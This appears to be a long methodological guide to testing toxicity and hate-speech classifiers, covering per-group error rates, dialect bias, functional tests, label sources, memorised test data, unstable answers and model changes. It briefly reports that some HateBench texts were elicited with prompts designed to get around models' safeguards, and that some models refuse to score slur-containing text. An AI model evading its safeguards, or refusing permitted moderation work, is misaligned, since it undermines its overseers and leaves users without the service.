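A classifier that passes a test on a new community may still make more errors on comments about some groups within it. Suppose it wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 3%. If 200 of those 10,000 comments mention being gay and it flags 80 of them, the rate is 40% for that group of comments and about 2% for the rest. Averages can also hide missed abuse. A classifier that finds 400 of 500 toxic comments has a recall of 0.80, even if it finds only 8 of the 25 aimed at disabled people.

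Error rates can differ widely between groups in real systems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On the ToxiGen dataset, Google's service flagged 39.1% of harmless statements overall. But it flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of those were harmful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones (92.5%).

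### Two error rates for each group

The false-positive rate matters most to people who write harmless comments, so a tester calculates it separately for comments that are written by members of a group, are in a dialect or mention an identity. Recall matters most to people targeted by abuse, so the tester calculates it for toxic comments aimed at each group. The tester measures both rates on held-out comments at a fixed threshold and gives each a 95% interval. In the invented example, a recall of 8 out of 25 has an interval of about 17% to 52%, which is wide but still well below 80%.

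If the false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every group, the classifier satisfies the fairness criterion of equality of odds. But a gap between groups does not prove that the classifier responds to identity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the comparison assumes the labels are correct and the groups' comments are similarly hard to classify. If one group's harmless comments include more borderline cases, its false-positive rate will be higher even if the classifier ignores who is speaking.

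Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The highest and lowest observed rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 comments per group, and 4.6 points with 400. To check whether a gap exceeds chance, the paper recommends shuffling the classifier's errors among the groups thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. Comments from the same thread should stay together in the shuffle.

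In the same simulations, about 200 comments per group give an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 20% rather than 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to harmless and toxic comments for each group, and few projects could supply 200 toxic comments aimed at one group.

### Equal error rates and unequal precision

Suppose a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate in two communities, but toxic comments are five times as common in one as in the other.

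| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1,000 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| Toxic, flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless, flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The classifier flags 5% of harmless comments in both community A and community B. But if moderators hide every flagged comment, 36% of the hidden comments in A are harmless, compared with 75% in B.

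Better wording in the prompt can't remove this conflict unless it eliminates false alarms. In odds form, the precision formula from the first section (with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*) is

**precision / (1 − precision) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *f*)**

If *r* and *f* are the same in both communities and neither is zero, precision can be equal only if *b* is also equal. To reach a precision of 0.64 in B with a recall of 0.80, the classifier could wrongly flag only 90 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Harmless comments in A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those in B.

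If communities A and B have different base rates of toxic comments, a classifier with equal error rates in both will flag different shares of their comments, unless it flags harmless comments as often as toxic ones. The share flagged is *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*, where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of toxic comments flagged, and *f* is the share of harmless comments flagged. The two communities therefore differ by (*b*A − *b*B) × (*r* − *f*). If 10% of comments in A and 2% in B are toxic, even a perfect classifier would flag 10% and 2%, so it would not meet some people's definition of fairness, which is flagging the same share of comments in each community.

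The argument for equal error rates is that a person's harmless comment should not be more likely to be flagged because of how others in their group behave. Supporters of equal precision can reply that a flag should be equally likely to be correct in every group, and that people in B will see most flags as false accusations. For toxicity, equal error rates seem the better aim, because a moderator can make up for low precision by reading flagged comments before hiding them. But equalizing the rates by making the classifier worse for the better-served group would help nobody.

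### Identity terms and dialects

Researchers first measured these gaps in trained classifiers. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers can wrongly learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if abusive training comments mention it unusually often. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. A 2021 study found that a widely used scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

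*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an older but still popular trained model, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English. This ratio doesn't show how many more harmless comments the model would flag, because that depends on the threshold for flagging.

A prompt-based classifier can inherit such associations from its language model, and a narrow rule in the prompt, such as the one about "Karen" in the sexism prompt, can add new ones. The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B rewrite 3,000 sentences in five dialects and asked four language models whether each version was hateful. GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer for 8.5% of the sentences in African American English, 10.7% in Indian English and 10.5% in British English. Putting the speaker's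 ethnicity in front of the original sentence changed only about 2% of its answers.

Some of the changes probably came from the rewriting, not the dialect. One sentence about wanting to shoot children became a milder British sentence about giving them a "bashing". In 372 of 15,000 cases, Llama produced a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence, and a classifier that had correctly called the original hateful should change its answer when given the refusal. Counting all changes together also mixes new false alarms with newly missed abuse, so it can't show which group is worse off.

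*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small language models on ToxiGen statements in 60 language varieties, mostly produced by machine translation or dialect software. Accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in the standard language by only about 1.5 points for two models and 8 for the third. Similar accuracy doesn't show that errors affect both groups of speakers equally. If a dialect causes ten more false alarms and ten fewer misses, accuracy stays the same, but its speakers lose more harmless comments. The models also matched the human toxicity ratings only about 49% of the time, so they were similarly unreliable in both forms of the language.

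Toxicity classifiers may make more errors on text by non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a similar problem in detectors of AI-written text. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of American schoolchildren's essays to resemble non-native writing, the share that detectors wrongly attributed to AI rose from 5% to 57%. Toxicity prompts don't look for simple vocabulary, so this result doesn't show that they have the same fault. But they might misread a direct "You must explain this" from someone who doesn't know the softer English forms. A tester can check for this by having non-native speakers write ordinary requests and complaints, then comparing the false-positive rate with that for native speakers.

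### Functional tests

A functional test uses short constructed sentences with known answers to isolate one feature. To test a prompt written for GitHub text, a tester might write "As a [group] developer, I found this page confusing", fill the slot with each of 20 group names, and expect no flags. If the classifier flags the sentence only for some names, the name is the cause, because the rest of the sentence is the same.

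HateCheck also has sentences that use the same word for different purposes, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". Sabadin and colleagues report that its creators tested four systems, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs but almost all of those with harmless swearing.

#### The same sentence, different models

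*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences naming 125 groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.94 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. For sentences that praised Black people but referred to them by a slur, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.02 to 0.14 with OpenAI's service, depending on the slur. A site's choice of system can therefore decide whether such a sentence stays up.

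These scores are not error rates. OpenAI's service seemed to flag sentences above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.63, so the same score can lead to different decisions. Changing only the group's name can also change the correct answer. The study counts high scores for praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members as false positives, although many moderators would want to remove such praise.

Another of the systems, Mistral Large, often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Refusal rates can also differ between groups. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity, and the models refused more often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. Testers need to count refusals for each group, because software that treats a missing answer as "not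 toxic" will miss toxic text that the model refuses to score.

#### HateCheck in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to a company that develops detection systems, tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The table shows results for two of the systems, both language models trained for moderation. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it, and the hateful ones contain no slurs or swear words.

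| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models had their lowest false-positive rate in Hindi, but they also missed more hateful sentences in Hindi than in any other language. Reporting only the false-positive rate would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

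The study's claim that PolyGuard misses too much hate in Arabic is well supported, but its claim that PolyGuard also flags too much harmless Arabic text is not. In the researchers' own shuffling test, the differences in missed hate were far larger than chance would explain, whereas differences in false-positive rate as large as PolyGuard's would arise by chance about half the time.

The study's trained toxicity classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold treats the two languages very differently. Setting a separate threshold for each language would mostly exchange false alarms for misses, because in every language the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones little better than chance.

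#### Limits of constructed sentences

The hateful sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates. Like comments from the same repository, sentences from the same template are not independent, so the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences.

Constructed sentences also lack the surrounding thread, misspellings and private jokes of real comments, and test writers choose how many sentences of each kind to include. The failure rate on these sentences therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate on a site, as the HateDay results showed. Evaluators can use functional tests to find a fault and its trigger, but they need natural comments to measure how many people it affects.

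### Reclaimed slurs and a change to the prompt

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems, including GPT-4o and Perspective API, on 300 texts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. About half the texts came from Twitter, and most of the rest from the Learning from the Worst dataset. At least five members of the relevant community judged each text, and the majority judgment was that the slur was reclaimed in about 59% of texts. Agreement between the systems and these majority judgments, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and was below zero for nearly every system on the slur against Black people.

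The test may have been unfair to the prompted models because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the first prompt did not mention this. A second prompt added both this assumption and definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang attribute these effects to the definitions, but the added assumption could also be responsible.

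ShieldGemma is a Google moderation model that classifies text against a written policy. Adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 it would have scored by labelling every text reclaimed. The statement lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed texts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from general leniency. Anyone who adds an exception to reduce one group's false alarms should also measure recall on abuse aimed at that group.

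### Whose judgement sets the label

Chance and Chang used labels from community members, who are more likely than outsiders to recognise an affectionate insult or a coded threat. Earlier studies summarised by Sabadin and colleagues support this choice. In these studies, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, and annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic.

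Members of a community also disagree with one another. Chance and Pattichis (2026), who introduced the labelled texts in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found such varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs that they question whether membership alone can provide a reliable standard. Supporters of community labels can answer that researchers should therefore ask several members and report how their answers split, rather than ask outsiders.

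Another option is to collect labels from a cross-section of users, since a site's rules apply to everyone. But if 10% of users belong to the targeted group and only they recognise an insult, a majority of a random panel of five will call it toxic less than 1% of the time. A larger panel makes this even less likely. Giving targeted users' votes more weight would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

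Trained moderators who apply a written policy make more predictable decisions, and users can appeal by citing the policy. But consistent labels can reflect a definition that ordinary speakers reject. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, native French-speaking annotators labeled as hateful 55% of the French HateCheck sentences that the experts behind the test had marked as harmless. Defenders of a written policy can reply that a rule shouldn't change with each panel of annotators. Using a language model to settle the matter would add another set of biases, which differ substantially from those of human annotators, according to research cited by Dang and colleagues.

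A classifier's error rate can depend heavily on which panel labels the posts. Suppose that, of 100 posts containing a slur, a community panel labels 20 abusive and a general panel labels those 20 and 40 others abusive. A classifier that flags exactly those 60 posts makes no errors by the general panel's labels, but by the community panel's labels it wrongly flags 40 of the 80 harmless posts.

Testers should therefore report the error rates under each panel's labels before combining the labels. They can reasonably give most weight to the speakers' community when judging whether the classifier would remove harmless speech, and to the targeted group when judging whether it would leave abuse up. With reclaimed slurs, the two groups are often the same people, and some gay men affectionately use a word that other gay men never want to read. No set of labels can satisfy both, so the site has to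 choose a rule, publish it and test the classifier against it.

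## Memorised test data, unstable answers and changes of model

A sealed test set hides the labels from the person who writes the prompt, but not from the company that trained the model, which may have collected the same comments from the web years earlier. It also does not ensure that the classifier will give the same answers next week or that the model will still be available next year.

### Comments and labels in the training data

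A language model is contaminated when its training data includes test texts or their labels. Edman and colleagues distinguish text contamination, where the training data includes the comments, from text-label contamination, where it includes the comments paired with their labels. They think text contamination is highly likely for most of their 36 datasets because the texts come from public social media. GitHub threads are just as public. Text-label contamination is harder to assess because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of closed models.

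When a model is asked to judge a single comment, it gains little from having memorised only the comment's text. It can gain more if it has also seen a reply that objects to the comment, or a notice that a maintainer locked the thread as too heated. Memorisation is a greater risk in forecasting, because the rest of the thread determines the label. Imran and colleagues tested their prompts on the openings of GitHub threads from 2012 to 2018, and a model that had memorised one of those threads could in principle recall how it ended. Their results give no sign that this happened.

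A model that has memorised a dataset's labels can reproduce the annotators' decisions without applying the prompt. Labels enter the training data when a public web page contains the whole dataset, or when developers turn datasets into training exercises. Edman and colleagues openly did the latter. HIPPO's training questions include 12,767 code-review comments from the ToxiCR dataset, each with its "yes" or "no" answer. The researchers plan to publish the collection, and a later model trained on it could do well on ToxiCR's comments by recalling their labels. They also warn that if a dataset's definition always appears with that dataset in training, the model will learn to treat the definition as a signal for the dataset. A prompt that quotes the official definition might then cause the model to recall the labels it learned.

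Trained detectors suggest how large the effect can be. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors, mainly on machine-written text but also on ten datasets of mostly human-written text. Detectors did better on the datasets they had been trained on. Detoxify Original, which was trained only on a dataset of Wikipedia comments, had an F1 of 0.898 on that dataset's training split, 0.905 on the validation split and 0.737 on the test split.

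Detoxify had probably seen the validation comments too, so its score on them may not show how well it handles new comments. The training and validation parts add up to 159,571 comments, and Edman and colleagues list almost the same number (159,529, after removing duplicates) for the dataset's original training set. If so, Detoxify scored about 0.90 on comments it had seen and 0.74 on new ones from the same source, although the original test set may also have been harder.

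OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.999 on HateCheck but only 0.632 on the social media comments in Measuring Hate Speech. Shen and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect score may be due to HateCheck being part of the service's training data. HateCheck's sentences are clearer than real comments, which could explain some of the gap, but other moderation systems make many mistakes on them.

A general language model might gain less from contamination than these detectors did, because toxicity datasets are a tiny part of its training data. None of these studies tested a language model for memorised toxicity labels.

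### What the checks for contamination can miss

The most convincing check uses comments posted after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, because neither the comments nor their labels existed when the developer collected the data. But a stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages can add newer text. Recent comments are also about different disputes, so a lower score on them may mean only that they are harder to classify.

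Completion tests check whether a model has memorised a text's wording. Under one definition in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), a model has memorised a string if a prompt shorter than the string makes the model reproduce it. A tester can supply the first half of a long comment and compare the model's continuation with the second half. A word-for-word match on an unusual comment is strong evidence that the comment was in the model's training data, but it doesn't show that the label was there too.

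A model's failure to complete a comment proves even less, because the model may have learned the label without being able to recite the text, or may refuse to write out a slur. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers hid one of the four options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. The success rates were too low and too similar to show which models were contaminated.

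A third check is to paraphrase the test comments, which should lower accuracy if the model relies on memorised wording. Accuracy may not fall if the model has linked the label to the comment's meaning, and it may fall even without memorisation, since rewriting often softens an insult. Paraphrasing newer comments as well helps to separate the effect of rewriting from that of memorisation. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.83 on old comments and from 0.85 to 0.82 on comments posted after the cutoff. Rewriting alone seems to lower accuracy by three points, so memorisation might explain the other four points lost on old comments. If each group has 500 comments and rewriting changes whether the classifier is right on a tenth of them, a four-point difference is only borderline evidence of memorisation.

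How researchers obtained a test set is sometimes the safest evidence that a model has not memorised it. Edman and colleagues are confident that one test set, ParaDetox, was not in the training data because the organisers sent it to them and it is not freely available online. For their other test sets, they argue that most comparisons remain fair because both sides start from the same model. This is reasonable for comparing two prompts, but if the model has memorised the test data, neither prompt's score estimates how well it would do on new comments.

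### The same comment, a different answer

A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero it should always pick the most likely, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically". In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models sorted about 5,000 German survey answers into categories twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Mistral NeMo repeated its answers exactly. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 to 0.95 for Llama 3.2, where 1 is perfect. One possible reason for the differences is that a temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so the software may use a very small number instead.

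The same temperature setting can also affect models differently. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports that, at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs than GPT-4's.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 60,668 news comments for toxicity a second time in a later batch. Haiku changed its decision on 2.4% of them, or about 1,460 comments, but the estimated change in toxicity per level of reply depth moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Researchers studying trends could ignore that much noise, but it matters to the people whose comments a site hides. Agreement was lower in the conduct study, where only 86.33% of comments received the same set of flags in all three runs.

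Higher temperatures make answers less stable. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) asked models three times, at a temperature of 1, whether each post contained claims worth fact-checking. In the worst cases, only 77.7% of hateful posts and 70.7% of other posts received the same label every time. Adding one worked example generally made the labels more stable but may have reduced agreement with the human annotator, so stable answers are not necessarily better. Melis and colleagues tested hate-speech definitions and found that answers were highly consistent over three runs, though they tended to be less consistent when the definition listed exceptions.

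#### Wording and output format

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's labels less sensitive to the prompt's wording. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) used that setting and told four models to adopt one of 16 personality types. Their hate-speech labels varied noticeably with the type, although the definition of hate speech does not depend on the reader's personality type. A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only the wording, as with the three toxicity prompts in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). One tells the model to read the text carefully and respond with yes or no, and another simply tells it to perform data annotation.

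The answer format also matters. When Edman and colleagues trained HIPPO, it worked substantially better answering with a letter for each category than writing the category's name.

Models also give answers outside the allowed labels. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated HateBench with GPT-5-mini in place of human annotators. On the new texts, 124 of its answers were not one of the three allowed labels. A researcher labelled those texts by hand and found 70 (56%) hateful, compared with 31% of the whole dataset. Dropping such texts would therefore remove a disproportionate amount of hate speech. Becker and colleagues included the hand-labelled cases when they calculated GPT-5-mini's agreement with people, which overstates that agreement. Testers should count unusable answers separately, as they do refusals, and score them as the live software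 would treat them.

### Why repeated runs do not enlarge the sample

Running a classifier ten times on 400 comments produces 4,000 answers, but still only 400 comments. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy insults, it contains them in every run. Let *n* be the number of comments and *R* the number of runs. Let *B* be the variance between comments in their chance of a correct answer, and *W* the average variance between runs on the same comment. The standard error of the average accuracy is then

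**sqrt((*B* + *W* / *R*) / *n*)**

More runs reduce only the part that contains *W*. Suppose the classifier is always right on 74% of comments, always wrong on 14%, and right half the time on the other 12%. Its accuracy is then 80%, *B* is 0.13 and *W* is 0.03.

| Comments | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 3 | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 100 | 1.8 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.4 points |

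Treating the 40,000 answers from 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.2 points, which is nine times too small. Reporting only the spread between runs is also misleading, because the standard deviation of single-run scores here is 0.9 points, less than half of the uncertainty in any one score.

A useful report therefore gives, as its main result, the recall and false-positive rate of the exact prompt that moderators will use, with uncertainty intervals based on the number of comments. It also gives the lowest and highest scores from, say, three runs of each of five paraphrases written before the test. It should report the share of comments whose label changes separately for toxic and harmless comments, because a low overall share can hide unstable answers on the few toxic ones. Publishing only the best paraphrase's scores would be another way of choosing a prompt on the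 test data.

A majority vote over several runs is a different classifier from a single run. If each run has a 40% chance of flagging a comment, a majority of three runs will flag it 35% of the time. A site that will run the prompt once per comment therefore needs the scores of single runs.

### Moving a prompt to another model

*Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023) tested whether optimised prompts carry over to other models. It compared four prompts that optimisers had found for school mathematics problems with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step". The optimised prompts generally did better on Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, but on GPT-3.5 the plain instruction beat all four. Ye and colleagues concluded that prompts found this way do not reliably carry over. They noted that another team had found the opposite, and that the difference might be due to the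 limit on prompt length in their own experiments.

Replacing the model can also matter more than improving the prompt. In the same study, an OpenAI model given the plain instruction solved 60.9% of one set of problems, compared with a published 40.7% for its predecessor. The gap between two competing prompts shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6.

All of those models are old, but recent toxicity results show the same dependence. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Haiku flagged 22% of news comments. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a sample and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B flagged 57%. Moderators who replaced Haiku with Qwen and kept the prompt would have more than twice as many flagged comments to read. A prompt revision can also suit only one model. Renaming a category in the sexism prompt, for example, coincided with a better score for GPT-4o and worse scores for two other models.

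A published result therefore applies to a specific combination of prompt, model version and settings. Whoever wrote the prompt has adjusted the wording to suit how one model responds, and chosen the threshold to suit how that model distributes its scores from 0 to 100. A score of 50 from another model may mean something else.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. For HateBench, Shen and colleagues asked OpenAI's "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4-turbo" for statements about 34 groups, partly with prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. When Becker and colleagues later used the same model names, the number of hateful texts fell from 1,079 to 455 for the first model and from 321 to zero for the second. The open models serve as a check because their weights had not changed. They produced more hateful texts than before (OPT went from 310 to 742), probably in part because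 the later judge, GPT-5-mini, calls more texts hateful than people do. A stricter judge cannot explain the fall for OpenAI's models, so those models very likely did change.

### Which models can still be run

The July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which the conduct study used, still works in early December 2026, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027, along with two of the three dated versions of GPT-4o. The third, from May 2024, is already unavailable. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in comments on German newspaper sites, used that third version and gave its exact name, so readers can tell that they can no longer repeat the test. Imran and colleagues say that "GPT-4o" helped to label their threads but don't give the version.

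| Version | Used in | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | *Digital Guardians* | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 | Probably the repeat of HateBench and the comparison with HIPPO | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | The conduct study | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Possibly studies that name only "GPT-4o" | 14 January 2027 |

The October date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier version of the company's list. These dates apply to the API. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT website and app on 13 February 2026, and said in its announcement that the API would not change at that time.

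OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. It announced the January shutdowns on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead. A team that needs six months to label new test data may therefore run out of time.

Open models avoid this problem, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run them indefinitely. Imran and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 partly for this reason. Some companies do not disclose when they change a hosted model. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had updated the model behind Perspective API since the original HateBench experiments.

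### Repeating the test after an update

The text to be classified changes over time, as do the models. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, which contained far more swearing. People's language also changes as new slang and new disputes appear. To distinguish changes in the text from changes in the model, a tester needs to score both old and new comments with both the old and the new model. If both models do worse on the new comments, the text has probably become harder to classify. If the new model does better than the old one only on the old comments, it may have learned from a test set published after the old model was trained.

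Two models should be compared comment by comment, like two versions of a prompt. Suppose both label the same 200 toxic and 800 harmless comments.

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 150 | 28 |
| Only the old model flags | 10 | 12 |
| Only the new model flags | 24 | 36 |
| Neither flags | 16 | 724 |

Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and the false-positive rate from 5% to 8%. Overall accuracy falls just from 92% to 91%, although 82 decisions change. Only the comments on which the models disagree show which is better. If neither model had better recall, a split as uneven as 10 to 24 would occur about 2% of the time. If the two recall figures were treated as coming from separate samples, however, the difference would be within the usual margin of error.

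Whether the update is an improvement depends on the site. If 1% of comments are toxic, the share of flags that are correct falls from 14% to 10%, and moderators have about 50% more flags to read.

1. Save the frozen classifier and its raw answer to every test comment. Keep the copies outside the provider's tools, since OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.
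2. When a provider announces a shutdown, collect and label a fresh batch of recent comments in the same way as the first. Run the old model on it while that is still possible.
3. Run the old model twice on the same comments. The share of answers that change is the background noise. At Haiku's rate of 2.4%, about 24 of 1,000 decisions would change without any update.
4. Run the new model on both batches with the prompt and threshold unchanged, and count the unusable answers.
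5. Make the paired table for toxic and harmless comments separately, then for each category and group that matters. Read the comments on which the models disagree.
6. If the new model does worse, adjust the prompt or threshold on development data and test the result on another sealed batch.
7. Between announced updates, rerun a fixed set of comments every month. This needs no new labels, and a jump in changed answers above the background noise suggests that the provider has altered the model. Label a new random sample every few months as well, because rerunning old comments cannot detect a change in how people write.
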